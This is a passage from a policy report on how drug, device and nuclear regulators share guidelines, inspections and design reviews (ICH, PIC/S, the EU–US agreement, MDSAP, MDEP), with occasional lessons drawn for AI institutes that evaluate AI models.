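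AI institutes could adopt IOSCO's screening before they exchange companies' confidential evaluation results. They could check whether each institute is legally able to keep the results secret, and identify any gap in its powers. Obtaining the results would be harder, because an institute that can't compel a company to disclose them can share only what the company has agreed to provide.

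## Industry at the table: how drug makers and regulators write guidelines together in the ICH

Drug companies' trade associations helped to found the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) in 1990, and their experts still help to write guidelines that the companies then have to follow. Securities regulators, by contrast, exclude the firms they regulate when they exchange evidence, because those firms are often under investigation.

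### Why companies were there from the start

Before the ICH existed, a company that wanted to sell a new drug in Europe, Japan and the United States had to satisfy three sets of testing rules. All three were meant to show whether the drug was pure, safe and effective, but they differed in the details. If two regulators wanted tablets stored at different temperatures before they would accept an expiry date, the company had to store some at each. If they wanted different animal studies, it had to run both, even if the second was unlikely to reveal anything new.

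According to ICH's *30th Anniversary Publication* (2021), the ICH's six founding members were a regulator and an association of research-based drug companies from each of the three regions.

Companies were useful partners because they ran the tests. They knew what each study cost, how much its results varied and which studies had rarely changed anyone's mind about a drug. Regulators saw confidential applications from every company, while each company saw only its own. The industry also helped to pay for the ICH. Reducing the ICH's dependence on this money later became one of the aims of reform, according to *ICH Reform*, a presentation Lindström-Gommers (2016) gave as chair of the ICH's assembly.

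Patients had no seat at the ICH. Fernand Sauer, a former European Commission representative there, recalls in the anniversary publication that in the late 1980s only a few patient organisations had a voice even at the national level. The founding regulators thought the World Health Organization (WHO) could best represent patients, so they invited it as an observer.

The ICH's main conflict of interest differed from the one in banking. American and Japanese medicines regulators had little reason to fight over storage temperatures, but the drug companies, which took part in the discussions, had different interests from patients, who did not. A company usually gains from a shorter list of required tests, while a patient may be harmed if a missing test would have revealed a danger.

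### One file for every regulator

The ICH's *Common Technical Document*, agreed in 2000, set a common format for the hundreds of study reports that a company submits when it applies to sell a drug. Previously, regulators in each region wanted the reports in their own order and with their own summaries, so a company that had all the evidence it needed could still spend months rearranging it. European regulators, for instance, asked for reports signed by outside or company experts, while Japan had a separate format called a *gaiyo*.

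The common format divides an application into five modules.

| Module | Contents | Same in every region? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Application forms, proposed label and other local documents | No |
| 2 | Summaries of the evidence | Yes |
| 3 | How the company makes the drug and checks its quality | Yes |
| 4 | Laboratory and animal studies | Yes |
| 5 | Clinical trials | Yes |

A company can now write most of the file once and send it to several regulators, who can discuss an application more easily when they are all looking at the same document. An electronic version followed in 2003.

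The format solved what was mostly a coordination problem. Regulators still draw their own conclusions, so one agency can approve a drug and another can refuse it based on the same file. Other ICH guidelines determine which studies the company must run, and they are harder to agree on.

### How good clinical practice went through the five steps

The ICH's guideline on good clinical practice, E6, sets out the responsibilities of the company or other sponsor that runs a clinical trial, the doctors who treat the patients, the monitors who check the data and the committees that review the ethics. The first version appeared in 1996. In 2018 the ICH published a plan to "renovate" its guidance on trials, partly because researchers had begun to use new kinds of trials and data. It adopted the resulting third version, E6(R3), in January 2025.

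Any member or observer can propose a new guideline or a revision. A management committee of regulators and industry associations ranks the proposals, and the assembly of all members decides which to accept. If the members can't agree, only the regulators vote, but they must consider the industry's views in good faith. ICH reported in 2021 that the members had agreed on every topic, so the regulators had never needed to vote.

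A working group then takes the proposal through five steps.

| Step | What happens | What industry does | E6(R3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Experts write a technical document and sign it | Helps to write it and signs | From late 2019 |
| 2a | All members seek consensus on the document | Agrees or objects | May 2023 |
| 2b | Regulators adopt it as a draft guideline | Has no vote | May 2023 |
| 3 | Regulators consult the public, and the group revises the draft | Comments and joins the discussion; regulatory experts alone sign off | May 2023 to January 2025 |
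| 4 | Regulators adopt the final text | Has no vote | January 2025 |
| 5 | Regulators put it into practice at home | Complies | EU from July 2025; US guidance in September 2025 |

Industry experts have the most influence in step 1. The working groups normally meet in person twice a year, for a week each time. The anniversary publication describes members sorting out misunderstandings over coffee or after hours, and holding evening caucuses to see which groups are in trouble. One expert leads each group's scientific discussion, and since 2015 a regulator has also chaired each group to keep it to its timetable and procedures.

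For E6(R3), this stage took about three and a half of the five years. By the time industry lost its vote, its experts had already helped write the text. Regulators could still change or reject it, but they would have had to reopen compromises their own experts had accepted. Their exclusive right to adopt a guideline is therefore more useful for stopping a bad draft than for undoing many small concessions.

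One change in the guideline shows why the two sides could agree. Under the earlier versions, many sponsors sent monitors to hospitals to compare each figure in the trial database with the patient's medical record. In a trial that records 200 figures for each of 2,000 patients, that would mean checking 400,000 figures. If only a tenth of them affect the patients' safety or the main result, the sponsor could concentrate on those 40,000. E6(R3) encourages this by asking sponsors to match their checks to the risks. This saves the company money and may make the trial more reliable, since a monitor who checks every patient's height has less time to look for unreported heart attacks. But a sponsor could also use this freedom to check too little, and regulators would have to inspect the trial to find out.

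People outside the ICH get their formal chance to comment in step 3. ISPE, an association of pharmaceutical engineers, says that each regulator uses its own national procedure and that comments usually come through an industry association. Academic researchers also run many trials, and in 2016 more than a hundred of them signed an open letter complaining that the ICH had consulted them too little on the previous revision. The regulators made more effort to consult researchers and patients this time.

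Swissmedic, the Swiss medicines regulator, says the annex that followed in June 2026 also covers decentralised trials, in which patients may take part from home.

### What changed in 2015

For its first two decades, the ICH made decisions by agreement among its founders. In 2012 its steering committee gave regulators the final say on adopting guidelines, on the grounds that they were responsible for protecting public health. When the ICH became a Swiss association in 2015, it wrote this rule into its articles and put an assembly in charge. It also opened membership to regulators from the rest of the world (China's joined in 2017) and to other industry groups, such as makers of generic drugs.

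Industry associations kept some power. They can send experts to working groups whose guidelines affect them, and Lindström-Gommers notes that they may vote in the assembly on some other matters. The three founding associations have permanent seats on the management committee. EFPIA, the European association, calls its membership "an exceptional opportunity" to ensure that regulation keeps pace with innovation.

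Before applying for ICH membership, a regulator must have attended at least three ICH meetings in two consecutive years and sent experts to working groups. Like every applicant, it must also have already implemented the ICH guidelines Q1 (stability testing), Q7 (active ingredients) and E6 (good clinical practice).

After joining the ICH, a new member has to submit a plan for adopting five more guidelines within five years. Three of these cover reports of side effects. The others are the Common Technical Document and MedDRA, a shared medical dictionary that lets regulators recognise the same side effect under the same name. The new member should then adopt the remaining guidelines as soon as it can. In 2019 the ICH paid an outside organisation to survey whether regulators were applying its guidelines properly.

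These conditions give regulators a reason to do the work early, much as IOSCO required its members to obtain legal powers before signing its memorandum. Even long-standing members have to update their rules, because the guidelines keep changing. According to RAPS's *ICH adopts Q1 guideline on stability testing*, the ICH published a new version of Q1 on 26 November 2026.

The ICH had 8 members and 2 observers in 2015, and its membership has roughly tripled since then. In 2021 it had 18 members, of which 12 were regulators and 6 were industry associations. But membership in the assembly doesn't guarantee much influence over a draft. In May 2021 the founding and standing members, which include the three original industry associations, supplied 441 of the 759 experts in working groups, or 58%.

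### Did companies loosen the cancer tests?

Critics worry about *capture*, in which regulators come to serve the industry they are supposed to control. They have looked closely at the ICH's guidelines for testing whether drugs cause cancer, because these tests are slow and expensive, and a bad result can end a drug's development.

In *Reshaping the carcinogenic risk assessment of medicines* (2003), the sociologists Abraham and Reed conclude that harmonisation served mainly to make companies and regulators more efficient, rather than to make drugs safer. Their related article on toxicology standards in the 1990s, *Progress, innovation and regulatory science in drug development*, challenges the ICH's claim that it was making drug development faster without making drugs less safe.

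The guidelines themselves give them good evidence that requirements became looser.

| Question | Earlier practice | ICH guideline |
|---|---|---|
| When does a drug need a cancer study? | US: generally if patients take it for 3 months or more; EU and Japan: 6 months | Generally 6 months |
| How high should the top dose be? | US: the most the animals can tolerate | Other limits also allowed, such as 25 times human exposure for some drugs |
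| How many two-year animal studies? | Two, usually in rats and mice | One, plus a shorter test, for example in genetically engineered mice (1997) |
| Is the two-year rat study necessary? | Usually | No, if other evidence already answers the question (2022) |

A lower top dose can make a real danger easier to miss because a study uses few animals. Suppose a drug causes a cancer that rats never otherwise get, and it does so in 1% of rats at a low dose and 10% at a high dose. In a group of 50 rats, the chance of seeing at least one case is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%, at the low dose and 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or more than 99%, at the high dose.

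The value of testing a drug in a second species depends on how often that test detects a harm the first one misses. Suppose a rat study and a mouse study would each detect 70% of the drugs that cause cancer in people. If the studies miss drugs independently of each other, together they miss 9%, and dropping one raises that to 30%. If they always miss the same drugs, the share missed is 30% with one study or two. The argument over "redundant" tests is largely about which of these cases is closer to the truth.

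Defenders of the changes also point out that some cancers in rats are poor evidence of risk to people. For example, some drugs make a rat's liver break down thyroid hormone faster, so the thyroid works harder and can develop tumours. Humans are much less sensitive to this effect. A very high dose may also cause tumours simply by damaging tissue. Such results can keep a useful drug from patients, and each two-year study uses hundreds of animals.

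Before making the 2022 change, the ICH consulted publicly and tested whether the results of two-year rat studies could be predicted. Health Canada's *Proposed Change to Rodent Carcinogenicity Testing of Pharmaceuticals* (2013) records the consultation. Companies then wrote down their predictions before they knew the results, using evidence such as how the drug works, whether it damages DNA and what happened in shorter rat studies. Regulators judged the predictions separately and later compared them with the results.

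For some drugs, the rat study added nothing useful. ICH's revised guideline, *Testing for Carcinogenicity of Pharmaceuticals* (2022), therefore lets a company argue that it can skip the study, though it will usually still need one in mice. The European regulators' *EMA commentary on the ICH guideline for testing for carcinogenicity* (2023) says that most of the necessary evidence is available by the end of phase 2, the mid-sized trials in patients. It presents the change as a way to use fewer animals without compromising human safety.

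This is a fairly convincing reply for the 2022 guideline, because nobody could adjust a prediction to fit a result they hadn't seen. It is less convincing for the 1990s, when regulators relied mainly on past studies and the engineered mice they accepted as a substitute were still fairly new. Critics have since argued that the mouse tests have serious problems and appealed mainly because they were less likely to label a company's drug a carcinogen.

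Companies also never hid their interest in the outcome. *Rodent Carcinogenicity Testing* (Brennan, 2016) reported that when European regulators discussed the rat study in 2016, their stated aims included saving development resources and getting some drugs to market sooner. A cheaper test isn't necessarily a worse one, but in all four rows of the table, the ICH allowed companies to do less than at least one region had asked of them before. If the evidence is uncertain each time and half the founding members benefit from the same answer, a small bias could add up without anyone acting in bad faith.

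The cancer tests may not be typical of the ICH's work. The guideline on good clinical practice gave companies more duties in many countries, and other guidelines made them consider children and elderly patients, whom drug trials had often neglected. So the record doesn't support a general charge of capture, but it suggests that people with no stake in cheaper testing should scrutinize any guideline that removes a safety test.

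### Why device makers lost their seat

Medical device regulators began with a similar arrangement. In 1992 authorities from the EU, the United States, Japan, Australia and Canada formed the Global Harmonization Task Force (GHTF), with industry associations as full members. HealthExec's *GHTF disbands, new org to exclude industry* lists American, Japanese and European makers of scanners and other imaging equipment among the GHTF's steering committee members.

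In February 2011 senior regulators met in Washington and decided to replace the task force with a group led by regulators. GHTF (2011) gave several reasons. The task force had more or less finished its model for regulating devices, but its founders were not applying it uniformly. Its membership also no longer matched the world market. The regulators thought they could make more progress on day-to-day practice, and on sharing information and staff, if they discussed the details among themselves.

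They also wanted to move faster. RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation, reported that the new body would seek industry's advice but avoid long negotiations with it over wording.

Trade associations from all five founding jurisdictions complained that the regulators had acted "without advance consultation" and were undervaluing industry's contribution, according to MPO's *Members Only* (2011), an article by two device consultants. Despite the complaints, officials from the five founders met with officials from Brazil, China and the WHO in Ottawa in October 2011 to set up the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF). Gaffney's *GHTF Says Final Goodbyes, Shutters Website* (2012) reports that the old task force closed at the end of 2012. Companies can still speak at the forum's stakeholder meetings and comment on its work, but they have no vote.

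MPO suggests that Europe adopted the task force's guidance readily partly because industry helped to write it, but its own examples point to another explanation. The British regulator who chaired the task force's group on clinical evidence also championed the European guideline based on that group's work. An EU official who chaired the group on reporting accidents could likewise bring that group's ideas back to Brussels. This fits Slaughter's point that countries readily adopt rules written abroad when the same officials write them and apply them at home, and the new forum kept that advantage.

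Drug regulators also needed to talk without companies present, but they kept industry in the ICH's working groups. In 2008 they set up a separate regulators' forum alongside the ICH, where they could discuss how to put guidelines into practice. Device regulators took a different approach, probably in large part because they had different work left to do. The ICH was still writing rules for complicated studies that companies design and run, so companies could help a great deal. The device regulators had largely finished their rulebook and were turning to how their own agencies worked, including what became a single audit of device makers, and companies were mostly the subject of those discussions.

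AI companies build the models that AI institutes test, so the institutes may need their help to write good evaluations. They could copy the ICH by letting companies help draft the evaluations while public bodies decide whether to adopt them. But this would protect the public only if the institutes had enough experts of their own to notice when a draft made a test too easy. The same problem would arise, and probably be worse, in the industry-funded bodies that some people have proposed for AI.

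## How drug and device regulators rely on each other's inspections

The ICH's guidelines let a drug company run one set of studies for many countries, but each country's regulator may still send its own inspectors to the company's factories. They check whether the factories follow good manufacturing practice, the rules on clean equipment, accurate records and testing that are meant to keep quality consistent from batch to batch. If a factory in Denmark sells to ten countries, ten regulators may ask to see the same logbooks.

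GAO's *Drug Safety* (2024), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, states that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American medicines regulator, was responsible for about 4,200 factories in the 2019 fiscal year and made about 1,700 inspections. If the FDA can rely on a foreign regulator's inspection of a well-run factory, it can send its own inspector to one that nobody has inspected.

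### From sharing information to mutual recognition

Regulators can use each other's inspections to different degrees. The table runs from the least demanding form of cooperation to the most demanding.

| Step | What the regulator does | What it must trust | What the law must allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | Reads a foreign report as background and usually still inspects | That the other agency keeps secrets | Sending confidential reports abroad |
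| Joint inspection | Inspects together with another agency, sometimes by video | That the other inspectors are competent partners | Foreign officials taking part |
| Reliance | Decides case by case whether a foreign report can replace a visit | That this particular inspection was good enough | Decisions based on foreign evidence |
| Mutual recognition | Normally accepts the other side's inspections in place of its own | That the whole foreign inspection system is equivalent and will stay so | A formal agreement and the power to enter into it |

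The FDA works at several of these levels at once. Its arrangements with dozens of regulators are only confidentiality commitments, which let the two sides exchange reports but don't oblige either to accept them. FDA staff have to judge each of these reports individually, which takes a lot of time. One regulator sent a three-page report with so few details that the FDA couldn't use it. Under a mutual recognition agreement, the FDA first assesses the foreign inspectorate and can then use its reports in place of FDA inspections.

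Mutual recognition therefore requires much of the work at the start. Suppose that assessing an inspectorate takes as much work as 30 inspections. If the agreement saves ten inspections a year, it makes up for that work in three years. If the country has only one factory that exports, making up for it could take decades, and it makes more sense to decide case by case whether to rely on an inspection. Australia, Canada and Singapore already use recent inspections by trusted regulators in this way, according to *Strengthening the Use of International Collaborative Regulatory Assessments and Regulatory Alignment*.

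The World Health Organization (WHO) supports reliance as a general principle in its *Good reliance practices in the regulation of medical products* (2021). It wants national agencies to concentrate on work that nobody abroad can do for them, such as tracking side effects, checking products on sale and overseeing local manufacturers. IMDRF (2026) also recommends reliance for medical devices as a way to cope with limited resources.

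### A treaty that gave way to an informal scheme

In October 1970, ten European countries, including the United Kingdom, Sweden and Switzerland, agreed the Pharmaceutical Inspection Convention, a treaty on recognising each other's inspections of drug factories. It took effect in May 1971, and Graberg (2011), in *Inside PIC/S*, calls it the first mutual recognition agreement in this field.

Eight more countries joined the treaty, from Hungary to Australia. But by the early 1990s, European law no longer let EU member states make such agreements with outside countries on their own. According to PIC/S, the organisation that grew out of the treaty, no country could join after Australia did in January 1993.

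The regulators got around the problem on 2 November 1995 by setting up the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme, which runs alongside the treaty. The two together are called PIC/S. The Scheme's members are agencies rather than states, and PIC/S describes it as a "non-binding, informal" arrangement. Members do not have to accept each other's inspection reports, or even exchange information, according to Healthcare Packaging's report of a talk by the PIC/S chair, Paul Hargreaves.

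Membership grew after the regulators gave up a legal duty. The treaty had stopped at 18 countries, while PIC/S had 39 participating authorities by 2011 and 57 by the end of 2025. Some regulators outside PIC/S also use its members' inspections. *Measuring Progress of Regulatory Convergence and Cooperation* found that by March 2020, regulators in 18 of the 21 economies in the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum used certificates from PIC/S members to shorten or replace their own inspections, although only 13 belonged to PIC/S.

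These certificates are useful because PIC/S is careful about whom it admits. An agency that isn't sure it is ready can first ask for an analysis of its gaps, which PIC/S says may take up to two years. When it applies, other members examine its laws, its licensing and quality systems, and the training of its inspectors. Then a delegation watches those inspectors carry out routine inspections. In the meantime, applicants can attend meetings and visit other members to see how they inspect.

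This test is more demanding than IOSCO's, which checks only whether a securities regulator has the necessary legal powers. An inspector may have the right to search an entire factory but not know where to look, and other inspectors can discover this only by attending the inspection.

PIC/S also reassesses existing members every few years. The EU does the same with its own national inspectorates and carried out nine on-site audits in 2025, according to EMA's *Annual report of the Good Manufacturing and Distribution Practice Inspectors Working Group* (2026). PIC/S, the EU and Canada use a common checklist to assess inspectorates, as Citeline's *PIC/S Interprets Checklist For Auditing Drug GMP Inspectorates* explains. This lets them use each other's audits too.

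### The agreement between the EU and the United States

In 1998 the EU and the United States signed a mutual recognition agreement with an annex on drug factories. The two sides never fully implemented the annex, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2026). Almost two decades later, the FDA had still not recognised any foreign inspectorate.

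The EU has no inspectorate of its own and leaves factory inspections to national authorities, so the FDA had to decide whether to trust each authority. The FDA also needed clearer legal powers from Congress, which in 2012 allowed it to recognise inspections by foreign authorities that it found capable of meeting American requirements.

From 2014, the FDA sent experts to Europe to watch EU officials audit each of the 28 national inspectorates, according to *Measuring the Impact of the Pharmaceutical Annex* (Abdoo, 2019). BioPharm International's *EU and US Pledge to Recognize Each Other's GMP Inspections* describes one case, in which officials from Norway and the United Kingdom audited the Swedish inspectorate while the FDA observed. The FDA also signed a confidentiality commitment with each authority and checked that authority's rules on conflicts of interest.

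The EU confirmed in June 2017 that the FDA's inspections were equivalent to its own. The agreement began to operate on 1 November 2017, when the FDA recognised the first eight EU member states. The FDA had recognised 20 by the end of 2018. It added Germany in June 2019 and Slovakia, the last of the 28, on 11 July.

The FDA didn't trust all 28 EU inspectorates equally. Footnotes in the FDA's *European Union (EU) Mutual Recognition Agreement* exclude Maltese inspections of sterile drugs, biological products and highly potent drugs. In Slovakia, the FDA recognises only inspections of factories that make a single chemical ingredient for medicines taken by mouth. Partial recognition let the FDA include weaker or less experienced inspectorates without relying on them for the riskiest products.

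The coverage has grown slowly in other ways as well.

| Product | Position in June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Most human medicines | Covered, in all EU countries since July 2019 |
| Veterinary medicines | Covered since May 2023; the FDA finished assessing the national authorities in May 2026 |
| Human vaccines and medicines made from plasma | Not yet covered |
| Experimental medicines, gene and cell therapies | Not covered |
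| Human blood, tissues and organs | Excluded |

Unlike PIC/S, the EU–US agreement is binding under international law, but the 1998 version was also binding and achieved little until the FDA had legal authority at home and its staff had watched audits of European inspectors. The agreement still lets either side inspect in the other's territory at any time. The FDA may want to do so after an informant's tip, for instance, or when it expects a case to go to court. It also has to inspect some European factories because American law treats sunscreen and anti-cavity toothpaste as drugs, while European regulators treat them as cosmetics.

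### How many inspections the agreement saves

By December 2019 the FDA had put off 157 inspections in the EU after reading its partners' reports. According to an FDA report quoted in *MRA*, an article on a site for manufacturing specialists, the mutual recognition agreement between the US and the EU cut the agency's routine inspections in the EU by 25% that year. European inspectors also made 29 visits at the FDA's request, and the FDA made 14 for them.

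Later figures come from GAO and from two series of FDA reports.

| Fiscal year | Partner inspections that the FDA used or recognised |
|---|---|
| 2019 | About 100 |
| 2020 | More than 160 |
| 2023 | Almost 200 |
| 2024 | 206 in one FDA report, 198 in the other |
| 2025 | 392 in one FDA report, 61 in the other |

The FDA used about twice as many partner inspections in 2024 as in 2019, but the rise wasn't steady. According to GAO, the number fell in 2021 and 2022, when all regulators were inspecting less, and recovered in 2023. The figures for 2025 are hard to interpret because two FDA reports that nearly agree for 2024 differ widely. The *Annual Report on Inspections of Establishments* counts 392 routine partner inspections, 368 of them in the EU, but the *Report on the State of Pharmaceutical Quality* counts only 61. The first report includes veterinary drugs and more biological products,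 but it did in 2024 too, so this can't easily explain the gap.

According to GAO, between fiscal years 2019 and 2023 the FDA's own inspections fell by 71% in Germany, from 69 to 20, and by 36% across all foreign countries. In Switzerland, where mutual recognition began only in 2023, they rose from 29 to 37. This is what one would expect if the agreement works, but the comparison is rough, since inspections also fell by more than half in Canada, which had no mutual recognition agreement with the FDA.

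However, *More FDA Inspections again*, from the same specialist site, reports that FDA inspections in the EU rose in 2023 and that about three quarters of them concerned work the agreement covered.

EFPIA's *Annual Regulatory GMP/GDP Inspection Survey 2025 Data* (2026) collects reports from research-based drug companies about regulators around the world. The companies reported 25% fewer inspections than in 2015–2019. Yet one American site reportedly had nine inspections by Japanese regulators and one by Australian regulators in a single year, although some of the Japanese inspections may have been document reviews. According to EFPIA, some agencies' internal rules still require them to inspect a factory themselves at least every five years. Others reject a foreign report because it describes the scope of the inspection in slightly different words. The companies have an interest in fewer inspections,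 but these obstacles seem real.

Companies also save on testing. Since July 2019, importers in the EU no longer have to repeat quality tests on human medicines made and tested in the United States.

All of this measures work that regulators and companies avoided, not whether regulators missed more dangerous factories as a result or found more with the time they saved. Abdoo reports that a committee of the US National Academies looked at such agreements around the world and found surprisingly little data on how well they worked.

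### One audit for five device regulators

The EU–US agreement doesn't cover medical devices. For these, Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States have the Medical Device Single Audit Program, which originated in the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF). The program began as a pilot in 2014 and has operated fully since 2017.

A manufacturer hires a private auditing organisation, usually a certification company, to do the audits in place of the regulators. The auditors visit every year in a three-year cycle. They check the manufacturer against ISO 13485, the international standard for quality management in device companies, and against the special requirements of the countries where it sells. The five regulators decide which auditing organisations may take part, inspect their offices and watch some of their audits.

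The auditors grade each failing from 1 to 5. They start with this table:

| | First time | Repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect effect on the device, such as poor control of documents | 1 | 2 |
| Direct effect on the device, such as poor control of production | 3 | 4 |

They add a point if the company has no written procedure for the requirement, and another if it has released faulty devices, up to a maximum of 5. Suppose a maker of surgical needles hasn't checked that its sterilising process works. This failure has a direct effect, so its grade starts at 3. The company has no written procedure for the check, which raises the grade to 4, and it has already shipped needles that weren't sterile, which raises it to 5. The auditors must alert the regulators within five working days if they find a single grade 5, or three or more grade 4s.

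Grading by formula makes it harder for a lenient auditor to call a serious problem minor. It also lets five agencies interpret one report the same way, though they still use it differently.

| Country | What the regulator does with the report |
|---|---|
| Australia | Uses it as evidence when deciding whether a device may go on the market |
| Brazil | Can use it instead of its own inspection when certifying makers of higher-risk devices |
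| Canada | Requires a certificate from the programme before it will license most devices |
| Japan | Can use it to skip an on-site inspection or reduce the documents it asks for |
| United States | Accepts it in place of routine inspections, but not those that follow a specific concern |

Because this is reliance rather than mutual recognition, countries with quite different laws can take part.

Canada made the programme compulsory from January 2019 for all but the lowest-risk devices. It had already required audits by private companies under a national scheme, so the change replaced one compulsory audit with another that four other countries could also use. Small manufacturers complained about the cost, and a company with few Canadian customers could find it cheaper to leave the market than to pay for the audit.

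Canada's decision to require the audit probably mattered a great deal to the programme. A company that sells only in the United States has little reason to volunteer, because it would have to pay for a yearly audit, while the FDA's routine inspections are free and less frequent. A company that also sells in Canada needs the audit anyway and can use the same report elsewhere at little extra cost. One member with the legal power to require participation can therefore make a voluntary arrangement worthwhile for everyone else.

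### Choosing whom to rely on

A small agency can't send experts to watch 28 inspectorates. For years, many agencies relied instead on what WHO called "stringent regulatory authorities", mostly regulators that had been ICH members or observers before its reform in 2015. This was convenient, but the label depended largely on early involvement in the ICH rather than the quality of a regulator's work, so an excellent regulator in South Korea or Singapore could be left out.

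WHO has been replacing this label with its own list since 2022. It first benchmarks an agency against more than 250 indicators and assigns it one of four maturity levels. If the agency reaches at least the third level, WHO can then examine how it performs in practice. WHO lists authorities for particular functions, so a country can rely on an agency's factory inspections without relying on, say, its monitoring of side effects. In October 2023, WHO listed the first three authorities, those of South Korea, Singapore and Switzerland. The FDA and most European regulators followed in 2024.

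When WHO lists an agency, it does part of the preliminary work that the FDA did for itself in Europe, and makes the result available to countries that could never have afforded that work. Countries aren't obliged to rely on a listed agency. The list started with medicines and vaccines, and in late 2025 WHO was discussing whether to extend it to medical devices.

### What can go wrong

Good inspectorates can report different findings even when they inspect the same party. *Descriptive Analysis of Good Clinical Practice Inspection Findings* compared 49 cases between 2009 and 2015 in which the FDA and the EMA had both inspected the same clinical investigator, trial sponsor or contractor. The EMA recorded 620 findings and the FDA 335. These were inspections of clinical trials rather than factories, and the EMA may have written up smaller problems or split them into more items. Even so, a regulator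 that relies on a foreign report needs to know whether the inspectors who wrote it tend to record many findings or few.

Reliance also requires people who can read the inspection report critically. *Expanding global access to essential medicines* points out that reliance works only if local inspectors have unredacted reports and the skills to interpret them. An agency that stops inspecting will gradually lose those skills, since people learn to recognize a worrying factory mainly by visiting factories.

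As the FDA relies more on European inspection reports, a larger share of its remaining foreign trips are to India and China. These trips are longer and harder, and travel is already the main reason its inspectors leave. By May 2024, about 63% of its inspectors had been in the job for less than five years, and a new inspector needs two to three years of experience before inspecting abroad alone. Reliance has taken away some of the easier trips, but it isn't the only cause of this turnover.

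An agency can also avoid an expensive trip by relying on another agency's inspection abroad. Since 2020, the FDA has accepted inspections that European regulators carry out outside Europe, in countries such as India and China. It used about 30 of these reports in the 2021 fiscal year but fewer than five in 2023, because European inspectors were travelling less. The EU began to rely on FDA inspections in such countries in October 2025. If each side relies on the other to inspect, a factory in India may get fewer inspections than either intended.

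The most serious risk is that a mistake in one inspection affects every country that relies on that inspection. Suppose two regulators can each make 100 inspections a year, 5% of factories have a serious fault, an inspector finds such a fault 80% of the time, and the two regulators' inspectors miss faults independently.

| | Factories inspected | With a serious fault | Faults found |
|---|---|---|---|
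| Both regulators inspect the same 100 | 100 | 5 | 4.8 |
| Each inspects a different 100 | 200 | 10 | 8 |

By relying on each other's inspections, the two regulators find more dangerous factories overall. But a dangerous factory that gets one visit instead of two escapes notice one time in five rather than one in 25, and both countries then go on buying its drugs. Inspectors with the same training and checklist will often miss the same things, so skipping the second visit loses less than the table assumes. But a blind spot in their shared method could last for years.

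The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. A German certification company that PIP paid had approved its quality system, which under EU law allowed PIP to sell the implants in every member state. The auditors announced their visits in advance, and PIP hid the evidence. In 2000 the FDA inspected PIP's factory, which also made saline implants, and sent the company a warning letter about serious violations of manufacturing rules. PIP kept selling in Europe until 2010, when French inspectors visited the company themselves after surgeons reported unusual numbers of ruptures. By then hundreds of thousands of women around the world had the implants.

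A second inspection by another agency would have been worthwhile here. Regulators can keep some of the protection that second inspections provide without duplicating every one, for example by repeating a small random share of their partners' inspections without warning. They also need to tell each other quickly when an inspection turns out to be wrong, because every agency that relied on it has to reconsider its decision.

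AI institutes could begin by watching one another run evaluations, as PIC/S inspectors do with inspections. This would require an invitation and confidentiality rules but no new legal powers, and it would help the institutes judge whose results to trust. If they later rely on a single institute's evaluation of a frontier model, they should still repeat some of the tests, because otherwise they would all miss any dangerous capability that the one institute missed.

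## How nuclear regulators review the same reactor design together

A medicines regulator that relies on a foreign inspection mostly accepts findings of fact, such as whether a factory kept its equipment clean. A nuclear regulator considering a new reactor also has to judge whether the design is safe enough. From the mid-2000s, several regulators had to make this judgement about the same designs. The French company Areva, for example, was building its new reactor, the EPR, in Finland, and France, China and the United Kingdom planned to build EPRs too. Each country had its own safety rules, and each regulator was fully responsible for the licences it granted, so the same design had to go through a separate review in each country.

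### The Multinational Design Evaluation Programme

In 2005 the American, French and Finnish regulators were cooperating on the EPR reactor design. The following year this cooperation became the Multinational Design Evaluation Programme (MDEP). The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) provided the secretariat. MDEP started with regulators from ten countries and had 16 by 2017, according to the NEA's *Multinational Design Evaluation Programme Phase 1 Summary Report*.

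Most of the work took place in small groups. Six groups each dealt with one type of reactor: the EPR, the American AP1000, the South Korean APR1400, the Russian VVER, the Chinese HPR1000 and the advanced boiling water reactor. Regulators joined the groups for the designs that concerned them and could leave later. Finland, for example, left two groups after a planned reactor was cancelled in 2015. Three more groups dealt with subjects common to many designs: digital control systems, the technical codes for parts that hold pressure, and inspections of component makers.

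When the members of a group reached the same conclusion, they could publish it as a common position. They published 39 of these by the end of 2021, along with 43 technical reports. Common positions are soft law, and a regulator that wants to adopt one has to do so through its usual national process. The cover sheet names the regulators that support the position, those that have no objection and those that disagree. (The Basel Committee recorded objections to its 1988 accord without saying whose they were.)

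One common position gives guidance on tests that a builder carries out only on the first plant of a new design. If a later plant is similar enough, its owner may be able to count the first plant's result instead of repeating the test. This is probably the clearest way the programme could save work, since it lets a regulator in one country use a result from another.

### What three regulators found in the EPR

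A reactor needs control systems for normal operation and safety systems that take over when something goes wrong. The EPR used two computer platforms for these systems. Teleperm XS, developed for nuclear plants, handled most of the reactor's protection. SPPA-T2000, an ordinary industrial system, handled normal operation and some of the protection.

The two platforms exchanged a lot of data, which made it harder to show that they wouldn't fail together. EDF, the French electricity company, and Areva claimed that Teleperm XS would fail no more than once in every 100,000 times the plant needed it, and SPPA-T2000 no more than once in 10,000. If the failures are unrelated, both fail together once in a billion times:

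10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁹.

But suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that a corrupted message passes from one platform to the other and disables both. The chance of both failing is then about one in a million, a thousand times higher than claimed, however reliable each platform is by itself.

The Finnish regulator, STUK, first raised questions in December 2008, three years into construction of Finland's EPR, Olkiluoto 3. STUK's head, Jukka Laaksonen, wrote to Areva's chief executive to criticise the lack of progress on the control systems. Nuclear Engineering International reported that, after the letter leaked, Laaksonen said experts had made little progress in almost a year of talks and confirmed that STUK still lacked an adequate picture of how the systems fitted together.

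The British nuclear regulator, then part of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), raised a formal issue in April 2009. Its letter to EDF and Areva, *UK EPR Control and Instrumentation (C&I) Architecture* (2009), called the design "overly complex". Less important systems could send commands to the most important ones, whereas British practice was to let data flow only the other way. The regulator also thought the reliability claims would be difficult or impossible to prove. The usual limit for a claim about a single computer-based system was one failure in 10,000. Even at Sizewell B, a British plant with a non-computerised backup, the claim for the two protection systems together was only one in ten million.

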